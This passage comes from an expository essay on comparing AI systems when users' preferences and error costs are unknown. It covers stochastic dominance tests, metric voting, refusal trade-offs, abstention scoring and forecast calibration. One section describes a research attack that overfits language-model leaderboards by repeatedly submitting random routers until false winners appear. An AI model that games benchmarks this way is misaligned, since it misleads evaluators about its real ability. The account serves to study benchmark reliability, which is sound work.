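The construction can also contradict itself when ordinal and cardinal criteria are mixed, because it compares the size of improvements on the cardinal criteria alone. If two outcomes have the same number of refusals but different severity grades, the improvement from one to the other has size zero, so their utilities must be equal. But the outcome with the better grade must also have the higher utility. One repair is to count one improvement as larger than another only if it also starts no higher and ends no lower than the other on every ordinal criterion.

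Jansen and colleagues' main experiment avoids this difficulty because it treats all the criteria as cardinal. It compares eight classifiers on 16 public data sets by accuracy and two other common criteria. Gradient-boosted trees, a method that combines many small decision trees, dominated the other seven classifiers in the sample. When the researchers treated the same criteria as ordinal, only 2 of the 28 pairs remained comparable. Most of the ordering therefore came from the assumption that distances between scores are meaningful. That assumption may be acceptable for accuracy, where a one-point difference means the same thing anywhere on the scale, but it would be hard to defend for harm scores.

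A permutation test checks whether an apparent dominance could be due to chance. It pools two classifiers' results, divides them at random many times, and compares the linear program's answer for the real data with its answers for the random divisions. A significant result is evidence that the two sets of results differ in the direction of dominance, which is weaker than evidence of dominance itself. The basic form of the test found only one significant pair, and none after a correction for the number of comparisons.

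The test has little power because the smallest advantage is exactly zero whenever there is dominance, however strong the dominance is. The researchers therefore added a threshold δ, requiring every strict improvement to raise utility by at least δ. With δ at 0.00001, gradient-boosted trees came out significantly ahead of five of the seven other methods. In a simulation with seven artificial classifiers whose true order was known, the test recovered more of that order with the threshold than without it in all 12 scenarios.

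### Keeping a set of policies for an unknown user

A developer who cannot rank the candidates can keep the undominated ones and let each user choose later. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2021) applies a version of this to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by trial and error. Most earlier work with several objectives averaged the outcomes and then applied the user's utility function to the averages. Hayes and colleagues instead apply the utility function to each outcome and then average the results, which they call expected scalarised returns. In their example, a power plant's average emissions matter if the law limits emissions over a year, but the spread also matters if the plant pays a fine for every day above a limit.

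*Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Röpke, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) uses two medical treatments to show that the difference can reverse a choice. The first has an equal chance of being fully effective but uncomfortable (1, 0) or comfortable but useless (0, 1). The second reliably gives 0.45 on both measures. The first has the better average on each measure, 0.5 against 0.45. But a patient who wants a balance, and whose utility is the product of the two numbers, gets 0 from either outcome of the first treatment and 0.2025 from the second. A developer who discarded options with worse averages would discard the better treatment for this patient.

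Under the rule that Hayes and colleagues propose, X dominates Y if, for every pair of levels, X is no more likely than Y to end up at or below both levels at once, and is less likely for at least one pair. They say that dominance is enough for every user who prefers more of each objective to prefer X. This is true for one objective but not for two. S dominates J under the rule, because J is more likely to do both harms and the two are equal in every other comparison, yet someone who judges by the number of users harmed prefers J. The theorem behind the rule excludes such people by assuming a cross-derivative of zero or less, but the paper's later definitions drop that condition. The paper also offers a second test as equivalent, based on the chance of doing better than a given outcome, but under that test neither J nor S dominates the other.

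Röpke and colleagues state the restriction and call the people it covers multivariate risk-averse. They also require X to be strictly better on at least one measure taken alone, so S doesn't dominate J here, because their separate harm rates are equal. But if S's two rates fell from 1% to 0.99%, S would dominate J under their rule. The patient in their own example, whose product utility has a positive cross-derivative, would still choose J, with an expected utility of 0.99 against 0.9802 for S. Only the coupling test is safe when the chooser doesn't know whether harms compound.

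Hayes and colleagues also built an algorithm that learns which policies to keep. For each option, it counts how often every combination of results occurs. At each step it works out which options are undominated, giving a bonus to those it has rarely tried, and tries one of them at random. In one experiment it compared five imaginary vaccines, scored from 0 to 5 for safety and effectiveness. After about 120,000 trials it kept two. The first never scores below 2 for safety or above 2 for effectiveness. The second usually scores 5 for safety and 4 for effectiveness, but has a one-in-five chance of scoring only 1 for safety. The flaw in the rule did not cause any vaccine to be wrongly discarded here, because a coupling shows that the first vaccine dominates all three discarded ones for every non-decreasing utility function.

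Counting every combination becomes impractical as the number of objectives grows, and it doesn't suit continuous outcomes. *Multi-Objective Coordination Graphs for the Expected Scalarised Returns with Generative Flow Models* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2022) replaces the tables with a neural network that learns a continuous joint distribution. It does this for wind farms, where more power can mean more wear on the turbines.

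### Metrics as voters

A leaderboard has to rank every model, but dominance may not give a complete ranking. One alternative is to hold a vote, with the metrics as voters and the models as candidates. Arrow's theorem, published in 1950, applies to votes with at least three candidates and at least two voters. It shows that no method can turn every possible combination of rankings into a consistent overall ranking while respecting unanimous preferences, comparing two candidates only by how the voters rank those two, and preventing any single voter from always deciding the result.

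In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found the problem in a real benchmark that records accuracy, speed and answer length for language models on 57 subjects. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three metrics, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. They found cycles like this in 51 subjects. Ranking the models by their average position avoids cycles, but adding one weak model can change the order of two others. On world history, adding Llama-2 moved Claude 3 Opus from above GPT-3.5 to below it. Such reversals were possible in 44 subjects.

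Arrow's theorem assumes that the voters' rankings can take any form, and metrics are more regular than that. Gordienko and colleagues examine three kinds of regularity that guarantee a consistent majority ranking, the first two only when the number of metrics is odd:

- *Single-peaked* rankings fit a line of models, for example from small to large, on which each metric has a favourite point and likes models less the further they are from it.
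- *Group-separable* rankings let one split any set of models into two groups so that each metric puts one whole group above the other, though metrics may disagree about which.
- *Distance-restricted* rankings are nearly unanimous, with any two metrics disagreeing about at most one pair of models.

At least one of the three conditions held on all 57 subjects in 46.5% of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics tested. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary for a consistent ranking, and majority voting produced one in about 94% of individual cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. But this success came mostly from metrics that measure nearly the same thing. The majority ranking was always consistent with three versions of accuracy, but only 81% of the time with one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics. When there is no consistent ranking, the paper recommends looking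 for a model that beats every other or, failing that, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it.

Dominance avoids Arrow's theorem differently, by leaving some pairs unranked. Jansen and colleagues point out that, in their version, whether one classifier dominates another never depends on which others are in the comparison. The averaged ratios that Rioux and colleagues use for ranking lack this property, since adding a model changes every average.

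Even a consistent majority ranking is a poor guide when some of the metrics measure harm. The ranking depends on how many versions of each metric the benchmark includes. Four of the six metrics in Gordienko and colleagues' main experiment are variants of accuracy, so whenever those four agree, they decide the result regardless of speed and length. The size of a difference between two systems also has no effect on the vote. If the metrics were speed, accuracy and harm, a system that was slightly faster and slightly more accurate than its rival would win by two votes to one even if it gave dangerous advice a hundred times as often.

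## Testing dominance on evaluation data

Every conclusion so far assumes that the chooser knows the outcome distributions. An evaluator has only a sample of outcomes from each system, which makes dominance hard to establish. Dominance requires an inequality to hold at every score, so a reversal at any score refutes it, and the reversal that matters most is often among the rarest outcomes.

### What a clean record proves

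System C (8 with probability 0.99, otherwise 0) has a 37% chance of completing 100 independent tests without a failure, and can then seem to dominate System A (4 or 6 with equal chance). If the true failure rate is q, the chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − q)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when q is about 3/n, so n tests without a failure give a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/n. For 100 such tests, the bound is about 3%, three times C's actual rate. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, and lowering it to 1 in a million takes about three million. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

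Showing that one system fails less often than another can also take many tests. Suppose X gives the worst possible reply 0.1% of the time and Y 0.2%. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives about 18,500 tests of each system as the number needed for an 80% chance of showing that X's rate is lower, at the 5% significance level.

Evaluators can run fewer tests by testing risky prompts directly. If the failure happens only on risky prompts, and these make up 1% of use, then 300 clean tests on risky prompts bound the overall failure rate at 1 in 10,000, just as 30,000 clean tests on ordinary traffic would. This bound may be too low if other prompts can also cause the failure, or if risky prompts make up more than 1% of use.

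### Which claim gets the benefit of the doubt

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis and rejects it only if the data would be very unlikely if the hypothesis were true. *Models for the assessment of treatment improvement* (Álvarez-Esteban, del Barrio and colleagues, 2016) describes three null hypotheses that researchers use when testing for dominance.

The most common null hypothesis is that X dominates Y. Rejecting it shows that X does not dominate, but failing to reject it may only mean that the sample was too small. Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues call it "simply wrong" to treat a failure to reject as a guarantee of dominance. Lee and Whang illustrate their software by comparing the daily returns of Bitcoin and the S&P 500 share index, and conclude that the index dominates at second order. Their software takes dominance as the null, so this conclusion rests only on a failure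 to reject it.

Lee and Whang's software can test the joint null hypothesis that at least one candidate in a group dominates another. If the evaluator rejects it, every candidate belongs to the undominated set, so the chooser can't discard any of them.

Another possible null hypothesis is that the two distributions are identical, with strict dominance as the alternative. Both hypotheses are false for A and C, so rejecting the null would not establish dominance.

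To gather evidence for dominance, the evaluator needs non-dominance as the null. Unfortunately, if the scores can take any value, no test of this null is better than ignoring the data. Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues credit the result to Berger in 1988. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Suppose X really does dominate Y, and a test with a 5% error rate detects this 80% of the time from 1,000 samples.
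2. Now change X so that, with probability one in a billion, it scores lower than Y ever does. X no longer dominates, so the test may now declare dominance at most 5% of the time.
3. A sample of 1,000 has only a one-in-a-million chance of including the new outcome. The test must therefore still declare dominance about 80% of the time, which is a contradiction.

A test that declares dominance at random 5% of the time, without looking at the data, does just as well.

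One option is to test for dominance over only part of the scale. *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024), which studies poverty in Australia, tests the null hypothesis of non-dominance over a restricted range. For an AI system, a range that excludes the lowest scores would also exclude the failures that worry the chooser.

The evaluator can also use a short scale of grades. Five severity grades leave only four cut-offs to check, but affirming first-order dominance requires a real difference between the systems at every cut-off, including the lowest, where the earlier example needed 18,500 tests per system. If neither system ever produces the worst grade, there is no difference to find at that cut-off, and the evaluator can only bound each system's rate of that grade.

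### Watching results as they arrive

Evaluators often check results as they come in and stop once the answer seems clear. With an ordinary test, each check adds another chance of a false positive. *Betting on Bets* (Arnold, Choe and colleagues, 2026) develops tests that remain valid however often the evaluator checks.

The method works like a betting game. To test the null hypothesis that C dominates A, the evaluator starts with an imaginary dollar and runs both systems on the same prompts. Before each prompt, the evaluator stakes part of the money on a chosen score z. The stake doubles if C scores z or less and A scores more than z. The evaluator loses the stake if the reverse happens, and otherwise gets it back. If C dominates A, it is no more likely than A to score z or less, so the bet is never favourable. The chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 5%, so the evaluator can reject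 the null at the 5% level as soon as the money reaches $20.

With z = 3, the evaluator never loses money on A, because A always scores at least 4. If the evaluator stakes everything, the money doubles each time C fails. Five failures, which take about 500 prompts on average, turn $1 into $32. In practice the evaluator wouldn't know the best z in advance, so Arnold and colleagues spread the money over several values and shift it towards those that have made money so far. In one of their simulations, this method took 117 observations on average to reject a false null, compared with 126 for the best conventional method.

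They also applied it to baseball, where the outcomes of a turn at bat, like severity grades, can only be ranked. They asked whether batters do better against the pitcher Blake Snell on their third meeting in a game than on their first. After about 500 pairs of meetings, the imaginary dollar had grown to more than $100.

Winning the bet against C shows only that A has some advantage, a much weaker claim than dominance. Arnold and colleagues prove that no betting test of this kind can affirm dominance in every case where it holds. They can build a test that does so when there is a minimum gap between the distributions over a chosen range. A version for almost dominance remains an open problem.

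### Tolerating a small violation

Statisticians mostly respond to these difficulties by testing a weaker claim, that the violation of dominance is small, but they differ about how to measure the violation. Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues use the share of quantiles at which the supposedly better distribution is worse. Rescaling the scores does not change this share, which is convenient for grades, but the share ignores how bad the violation is. For C against A it is 0.01, whether a failure means a useless answer or a death. The measure can still detect declines that a comparison of means would miss. In one of their examples, with normal distributions, a new training programme raises athletes' average performance but lowers performance at 25% of the quantiles.

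Del Barrio, Cuesta-Albertos and Matrán (2017), in *An optimal transportation approach for assessing almost stochastic order*, instead square the gaps between quantiles. Their violation ratio for X over Y is

ε = ∫ (Q_Y(p) − Q_X(p))₊² dp / ∫ (Q_X(p) − Q_Y(p))² dp

where the plus sign means that only the quantiles at which Y is better count. They proved that, for large samples from bounded distributions, the estimated ratio is approximately normally distributed around the true one. No such result was available for Leshno and Levy's ratio at the time. The squared ratio has a statistical advantage, then, but it does not inherit the theorem that connects almost dominance to a class of utility functions.

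In the simulations, one pair of normal distributions had a true ratio of 0.01. With 1,000 samples from each distribution, the test correctly put the ratio below 0.05 in 93% of trials, but with 100 samples it did so in only 32%. In one setting with 100 samples, the test wrongly put the ratio below 0.01 in 18% of trials, when the ratio was exactly 0.01 and the intended error rate was 5%.

Machine learning researchers adopted this test to compare training methods. Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2022), in *DEEP-SIGNIFICANCE*, released it as free software, following a 2019 proposal by Dror and colleagues. Their motivating example compares two optimisers, Adam and RMSprop, over thousands of training runs of a model that labels parts of speech. Adam had the higher mean accuracy (92.2% against 91.9%) and the better worst run, while RMSprop had the higher median and the better best run.

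The package treats each training run as one observation, usually scored by its average over a whole test set. This suits a researcher who wants to know which method tends to train better models, but not someone choosing a system to deploy, because averaging hides rare failures before the dominance test is run. Ulmer and colleagues suggest a tolerance of 0.2 because it balanced false alarms against missed differences in simulations. Those simulations are a sensible basis for a statistical threshold, but they don't measure how much harm anyone would accept.

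In *Comparing Two Samples Through Stochastic Dominance*, Arza, Ceberio and colleagues (2022) explicitly require, among other properties, that a measure of dominance be insensitive to rare outcomes. A component with probability τ should change the measure by less than τ, so a 1% chance of disaster changes it by less than 0.01, however bad the disaster is. This requirement is reasonable for comparing the error rates of two optimisers, but it makes the measure unsuitable for assessing serious harms.

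### Ranking language models by their violations

Nitsure and colleagues extended the squared ratio to second order and built a procedure for ranking language models with it. It has six steps:

1. *Merge the metrics.* They convert each reply's score on a metric into a percentile among the replies of all the models, then take a weighted geometric mean of the percentiles. With equal weights, a reply at the 90th percentile on one metric and the 40th on another scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. They call the result a metrics portfolio and the formula an independent copula.
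2. *Compute the violation ratios.* At first order they use the formula above. At second order they replace each quantile Q(p) with p times the tail average at p. Either way, the ratio for X over Y and the ratio for Y over X add up to 1.
3. *Average over opponents.* Like Rioux and colleagues, they give each model the mean of its ratios against all the others, with lower figures better. They call the resulting comparison relative dominance.
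4. *Estimate the uncertainty.* They prove a central limit theorem for the second-order ratios and for the averages. In practice they use the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the existing replies with replacement, 1,000 times, and measures how much the results vary.
5. *Correct for the number of comparisons.* They divide the 5% error rate by the number of pairs. The published algorithm uses k² for k models, so with 12 models each test has an error rate of about 0.035%.
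6. *Combine the pairwise results.* A Borda count ranks the models by how many of these tests they win.

The central limit theorem assumes that scores are bounded and have a smooth density, which excludes systems like A and C whose scores fall on a few values. The bootstrap has a more serious problem with rare failures, because it can't draw an outcome that isn't in the sample. If C has no failures in 100 tests, its estimated violation ratio against A is zero in every resample, so the bootstrap shows no uncertainty about whether C dominates A, even though it doesn't. Even 5,000 replies have a 61% chance of missing a failure that happens once in 10,000.

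The algorithm as printed also seems to contain a mistake. The bootstrap standard deviation already shrinks as the sample grows, yet the algorithm divides it by √n again. With 5,000 replies, this would make the safety margin about 70 times too small. The published rankings are affected only if the researchers' code does the same.

The weights in the metrics portfolio are meant to represent how important each metric is to the user, which the chooser doesn't know. Its percentiles also discard the size of a failure. Pooling equal numbers of replies from A and C turns scores of 0, 4, 6 and 8 into percentiles of 0.5, 25.5, 50.5 and 100. Falling from 4 to 0 then counts about a third as much as falling from 8 to 4. Changing the score for a failure from 0 to −1,000 would not change any of these percentiles.

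The experiments used models that are now several generations old. The main experiment compared 12 models on 5,000 instructions, using eight automatic metrics. Flan-T5 ranked fifth or sixth by mean win rate, depending on how the metrics were combined, but eighth or eleventh under relative first-order dominance and last under relative second-order dominance. Mean win rate doesn't measure how badly a model loses, so it can overrate a model that gives some very poor replies. Using fixed tolerances of 0.08, 0.25 and 0.4 at second order changed the ranking only by swapping two neighbouring models.

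A second experiment measured the toxicity of five models' completions, with ten completions for each of about 20,000 prompts. Half the prompts were toxic. Judged on the completions alone, MPT 30B came first and Llama 2 70B last. Among the three Llama 2 models, the larger ones were more toxic.

### What happens to C's failures

For C over A, the violation is a 4-point gap over 1% of the quantiles, which contributes 0.01 × 4² = 0.16. C leads by 4 points over 49% of the quantiles and by 2 points over the other 50%, which together contribute 9.84. The first-order ratio is 0.16/(0.16 + 9.84) = 0.016.

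At second order the ratio is about 0.000003. It is this small because the gap between the curves is squared, and the curve for A is above the curve for C only for the worst 2% of outcomes, by at most 0.04. The violation is proportional to the cube of the failure rate, so if the failure were ten times as common, the violation would be a thousand times as large.

C does not dominate A at second order, but only because C has a 1% chance of a 0. With any tolerance that Nitsure and colleagues tried, that chance would have almost no effect on the result. C would pass the test, and it would rank above A in a relative comparison.

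A more severe score for failure changes the ratios, but not in a consistent way. A's mean is 5 throughout this table:

| Score when C fails | C's mean | First-order ratio, C over A | Second-order ratio, C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 0.016 | 0.000003 |
| −20 | 7.72 | 0.37 | 0.0005 |
| −100 | 6.92 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| −200 | 5.92 | 0.98 | 0.85 |

In the third row, the first-order ratio for A over C is 0.08, because the ratios for the two directions add up to 1. With a tolerance of 0.1, A almost dominates C at first order, while C almost dominates A at second order. True dominance can't produce this pair of results, because if A dominated C at first order, it would also dominate C at second order. The first-order result is also wrong for a risk-neutral person, who prefers C for its higher mean.

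If model X truly dominates model Y, a relative ranking never places X below Y. X's curve is at least as high as Y's everywhere, so against any third model, X has no more violation than Y and at least as much in its favour.

A higher rank in the relative test does not establish dominance. Nitsure and colleagues note that with only two models, their relative test is the same as allowing a violation ratio of up to 0.5. A higher rank then means only that a model's squared violations are the smaller share of the total. Some risk-averse stakeholders may still prefer the other model, and even a risk-neutral stakeholder can. For example, if one model always scores 5 and another scores 0 or 11 with equal probability, the first ranks higher, with a second-order violation ratio of 0.004, even though the second has the higher mean.

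One of Nitsure and colleagues' simulations has the same weakness. They compare two normal distributions, one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the other with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 2, and count a test as successful if it ranks the second higher. But anyone with constant absolute risk aversion above ⅓ per point prefers the first, so for them more data makes the test more likely to give the wrong ranking.

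The toxicity results also suggest that ranking above another model does not mean dominating it. When the toxicity classifier scored each completion together with its prompt, Falcon 40B came last on both the toxic and the non-toxic prompts, but second on the two sets combined. If the other four models had dominated Falcon on each set, they would also have dominated it on the combined set, because a capped average over both sets is an average of the two sets' capped averages.

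A chooser can still use the rankings to decide which models to examine first. For the final choice, the tail averages and the number of observations behind each are a better guide. The worst 1% of 5,000 replies is 50, few enough for someone to read.

### Using the same benchmark many times

These tests also assume that nobody used the test data to develop the systems. In practice, developers submit a model, look at its scores and improve the next one, so later models can fit quirks of the test set. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies how this problem grows when a benchmark has several criteria and users may weight them as they like.

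If a benchmark has a single score, its organizers can limit what they reveal about the test set by announcing only clear new records. With several criteria, many more models can be the best under some weighting, and each announcement reveals a little more about the test set. The test set must grow with the logarithm of the number of submissions if the number of criteria is fixed, but with the square root of the number of submissions once the number of criteria is proportional to that logarithm. For a million submissions, the logarithm is about 14 and the square root is 1,000, although the theorem does not specify the constant factors.

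Allouah and Duchi then attacked four real language-model benchmarks. They created thousands of routers, each of which used a random rule to send every prompt to one of two existing models. They submitted the routers, kept the rules that seemed to do well, and built a final router that followed the majority of those rules on each prompt. The final router often came first on the test set, even though it added no new ability.

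The attack was tested with two kinds of feedback. In one, the benchmark announced only new records on a combined score. In the other, it published a router's score on each task if no earlier submission had beaten that router on all of them. A false winner was a final router that came first on the test set but not on held-out questions. On average, 48.5% of trials produced a false winner with the combined score, compared with 95.2% with the per-task scores. The final router never came first on the held-out questions.

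This was a deliberate attack, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem. Earlier studies of single-score benchmarks found little harm from reuse. The result is still a concern for anyone who wants to publish an undominated set and let users choose from it, because publishing the set is very close to giving the richer kind of feedback. Publishing whole outcome distributions could have a similar effect, because every risk-averse utility function is a weighted sum of capped scores, and each cap therefore acts like another criterion. The danger may be smaller here, since the average scores at neighbouring caps are nearly the same.

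Requiring a clear improvement before publishing a result reduces false winners somewhat. On one benchmark, requiring a margin of half a percentage point cut their rate under the richer feedback from 93% to 67%. A simpler precaution is to keep a set of test prompts that no developer has received feedback on and use it only once, for the final comparison.

### From test prompts to real use

Even a fresh test set represents only the population its prompts came from, whereas an outcome distribution concerns the system's intended use. Differences between the two can change the ranking. In Nitsure and colleagues' toxicity experiment, MPT 30B produced the least toxic completions on toxic prompts, while Llama 2 7B did so on non-toxic ones. MPT also came first on the combined set, but half of its prompts were toxic. A service that rarely receives such prompts might do better with Llama.

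If the mix of requests is uncertain, the evaluator can test for dominance separately on each type of request. If X dominates Y on every type, it dominates Y for any mix of them, because the overall capped average is a weighted average of the capped averages for each type. Testing each type separately requires enough tests of every type, and fewer pairs of systems will pass.

This comparison only works if both systems would receive the same mix of prompts. A lenient chatbot may attract people who want harmful answers, and so receive risky prompts more often than a strict one would. In use, the lenient chatbot might then produce more harmful replies relative to the strict one than the evaluation suggests.

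Nitsure and colleagues collected about 200,000 completions from each model, using only about 20,000 prompts. More completions of the same prompts would show more precisely how each model behaves on them, but not how it handles kinds of requests that nobody thought to include. The 3/n bound has the same limit, since it applies only to failures that the tests could have triggered.

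## Classifiers and forecasts whose users have unknown error costs

Many AI systems only make a prediction, and the user decides what to do with it. A fraud detector flags a payment, and the bank decides whether to block it. A medical model estimates a patient's risk, and the doctor decides whether to order a scan. Developers can measure how often such a system is wrong, but the harm each kind of mistake does differs from user to user.

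### One curve above another

A classifier flags some cases and lets the rest through. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of cases deserving a flag that get one. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of the other cases that it flags. Most classifiers compute a score and flag every case above a threshold, so lowering the threshold raises both rates. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR against the FPR for every threshold.

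Let π be the share of cases that deserve a flag, M the cost of missing one and F the cost of a false alarm. The average cost per case is

cost = π·M·(1 − TPR) + (1 − π)·F·FPR

Dividing a user's expected cost by π·M shows that it is lowest where TPR − s·FPR is highest, with s = (1 − π)F/(πM). On the plot, points with the same expected cost for a user lie on a straight line with slope s, and points above that line have a lower expected cost.

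If classifier X's ROC curve is at least as high as Y's everywhere, then for any point a user might choose on Y's curve, X's curve has a point with the same false alarm rate and at least as high a hit rate. The user can therefore do at least as well with X as with Y, whatever the ratio of error costs.

When the curves cross, a chooser can still discard some candidates. Foster Provost and Tom Fawcett developed a method for this in the late 1990s and described it in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* (2001). The chooser plots every candidate, along with the two trivial classifiers that flag nothing and everything, and draws the upper part of the points' convex hull, which is the line a string would follow if stretched tightly over the top of them. Any classifier below this line can be discarded, because it never has the lowest cost, whatever the ratio of error costs. Each classifier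 at a corner of the line has the lowest cost for some ratio.

A refusal is a kind of flag, so the method applies to the strict and lenient chatbots compared earlier. The strict one stops 99.8% of risky prompts and refuses 12% of harmless ones, and the lenient one stops 99% and refuses 2%. Suppose the developer adds a medium version that stops 99.2% and refuses 7%. Neither of the others dominates it, because it refuses fewer harmless prompts than the strict version and stops more risky ones than the lenient version. But sending each request to the strict or the lenient version with equal probability would stop 99.4% of risky prompts at the same 7% refusal rate, so the chooser can drop the medium version.

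Users lose nothing if the developer drops the medium version, even if the developer can't mix the other two. The mixture's error cost is the average of the strict and lenient versions' error costs, so at least one of them does no worse than the mixture. This assumes that error costs add up across requests. A stakeholder with fixed limits, say 9% refusals and 0.9% harmful replies, would accept the medium version or the mixture but reject both the strict and lenient versions.

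If one request in a hundred is risky, the string gives the cheapest version for each cost ratio:

| One harmful reply is as bad as | Cheapest option |
|---|---|
| fewer than 2 needless refusals | answer everything |
| 2 to about 1,240 | lenient version |
| about 1,240 to 43,560 | strict version |
| more than 43,560 | refuse everything |

If only one request in a thousand were risky, these boundaries would be about ten times as high, but the string would not move, because each rate covers only one kind of request. The method therefore works even when both the mix of requests and the costs are unknown. It does not determine which of the remaining versions to choose.

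The area under the ROC curve, a popular summary, hides that choice. Joining each version's point to those of the two trivial classifiers gives an area of 0.985 for the lenient version and 0.939 for the strict one, yet the strict version is better for anyone who thinks a harmful reply is as bad as 2,000 refusals.

### When a model should decline to answer

A similar trade-off arises when a language model lacks the information to answer a question. The model can answer correctly, answer wrongly or decline to answer. A natural score is the percentage of correct answers minus k times the percentage of wrong ones, where k is how bad a wrong answer is compared with how good a right one is. The value of k varies between users, and a model's developer rarely knows it.

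*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, has results that allow a comparison at every k. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly and had a net score (percentage correct minus percentage wrong) of 46, so it answered 22% wrongly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, meaning that it gave wrong answers to 11% of the questions it did not get right. If c is the share it got right, then c − 0.11(1 − c) = 0.54, so it got about 59% right and 5% wrong.

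| Model | Right | Wrong | Score at k = 0 | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 68 | 57 | 46 | −42 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 59 | 56 | 54 | 36 |

The two scores are equal at k ≈ 0.54, or between 0.48 and 0.60 allowing for rounding in the published figures. Fable is better for users with a lower k, who might be programmers whose tests will catch a wrong answer or researchers who want leads they will look up anyway. Gemini is better for users with a higher k, such as a pharmacist checking a dose, whose k is much higher, or anyone whose software acts on unchecked answers. Fable's answers are worse than no answers when k is above about 3, and Gemini's when k is above about 13.

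The firm's headline ranking uses k = 1 and so puts Gemini first, while its accuracy ranking uses k = 0 and puts Fable first. Claude Opus 5.5 came second in the headline ranking, with a net score of 48. To be the best of the three for some value of k, it would have to answer about 66% of the questions correctly. It achieved about that accuracy at a slightly lower effort setting, so the published figures aren't enough to tell whether any k would make it the best.

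Newer models are not necessarily more careful. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. At that rate, the model would need to answer 71% of the questions correctly to match Gemini's net score.

The value of k also determines when a model should answer. If an answer has probability q of being right, giving it is worthwhile when q − k(1 − q) is positive, or q > k/(1 + k). That threshold is 50% at k = 1 and 83% at k = 5. A developer who trains a model to decline below a fixed threshold has chosen k for every user. The developer could instead have the model attach a probability to each answer and let users set their own thresholds, a use that Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025) mention in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*.

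### Information that is better for everyone

In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) and a 1953 sequel, the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is at least as good as another for every user. A source sends signals whose probabilities depend on the true state of the world. Source Y is a garbled version of source X if someone who saw only X's signals could imitate Y by adding random noise. Blackwell's theorem is that X is at least as good as Y for every decision-maker, whatever their prior beliefs, options and utilities, if and only if Y is a garbled version of X.

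If Y is X with noise added, anyone who has X can add the noise themselves and act as they would have with Y, so they can't do worse. For the converse, the sources that one can make by garbling X form a convex set. If Y lies outside it, a plane separates Y from the set, and the plane's coefficients give the payoffs of a decision problem in which Y does better.

Consider three tools that flag wrong answers from a chatbot:

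| Tool | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| K | 90% | 10% |
| L | 70% | 30% |
| N | 50% | 0% |

Reversing a quarter of K's verdicts at random produces L exactly, since 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 10% = 70% and 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 90% = 30%. Nobody should therefore prefer L to K. But K and N are incomparable. A flag from N proves that the answer is wrong, which suits an editor who deletes an answer only when certain. K is no use to that editor because its flags are sometimes wrong, but it catches far more errors for everyone else. With only two possible states (the answer is right or wrong), Blackwell's test means checking whether one source's string in the ROC plot is everywhere at least as high as the other's.

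The theorem is close to second-order dominance in reverse. If half the answers are wrong, a user of K puts the probability that a given answer is wrong at either 90% or 10%, while a user of L puts it at either 70% or 30%. Someone who still has a decision to make benefits from K's wider spread.

### Taking a forecast at face value

Unlike Blackwell's decision-makers, most people who use an AI model don't know exactly how its forecasts relate to the truth, so they can only take its stated probabilities at face value. This works if the forecasts are calibrated, which means that the event happens in a fraction p of the cases where the forecast is p.

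Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to a batch of answers of which only 70% are right. A user with k = 1 accepts them and gains 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 per answer, so the overconfidence does no damage. A user with k = 4 needs a probability of at least 80%, so they also accept the answers and lose 0.5 per answer, when rejecting them would have lost nothing. The ROC curve cannot reveal this overconfidence, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

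Calibration is not enough to make a forecast useful. A model that is right 68% of the time and assigns 68% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help anyone tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

Comparing forecasts for all users at once is easier if we describe each user by a loss function, which is a utility function with its sign reversed. A loss is proper if reporting the true probability minimises its expected value. Gibbs and Tibshirani point out that any user who chooses the best action for the forecast they receive has a proper loss. They also use an older result that every proper loss is a mixture of simple losses, each belonging to a user with two options and one ratio of error costs. So if one forecast is at least as good as another at every ratio, it is at least as good for every user, however many options they have. Checking every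 ratio is enough here, just as checking every cap was enough for second-order dominance.

### One forecast for many losses

Two forecasts will often be incomparable even so. Omniprediction, which Gopalan and colleagues introduced in 2022, sidesteps the comparison by building a single forecast that serves each user nearly as well as a rule designed for them. The definition needs a family of losses L and a comparison class H, which is a set of rules such as all short decision trees. Let x be the known facts about a case, y the outcome (0 or 1) and p(x) the forecast probability that y = 1. For each loss ℓ, let a_ℓ(v) be the best action if that probability is v. Then p is an omnipredictor with error ε if, for every ℓ in L,

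E[ℓ(a_ℓ(p(x)), y)] ≤ min over h in H of E[ℓ(h(x), y)] + ε

The left side is the average loss of a user who acts on the forecast without access to data. The right side is the average loss under the best rule in H for that user, plus ε. All users receive the same forecast, though the best rule may differ from user to user.

The true probability of the outcome is an omnipredictor for any L and H, but learning it is usually out of the question. Gibbs and Tibshirani cite a classic bound for smoothly varying probabilities, under which halving the average error with ten input features can take about 4,000 times as much data. Competing only with the rules in H is much easier. Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2025), in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction*, set out an argument from earlier work that shows where calibration comes in:

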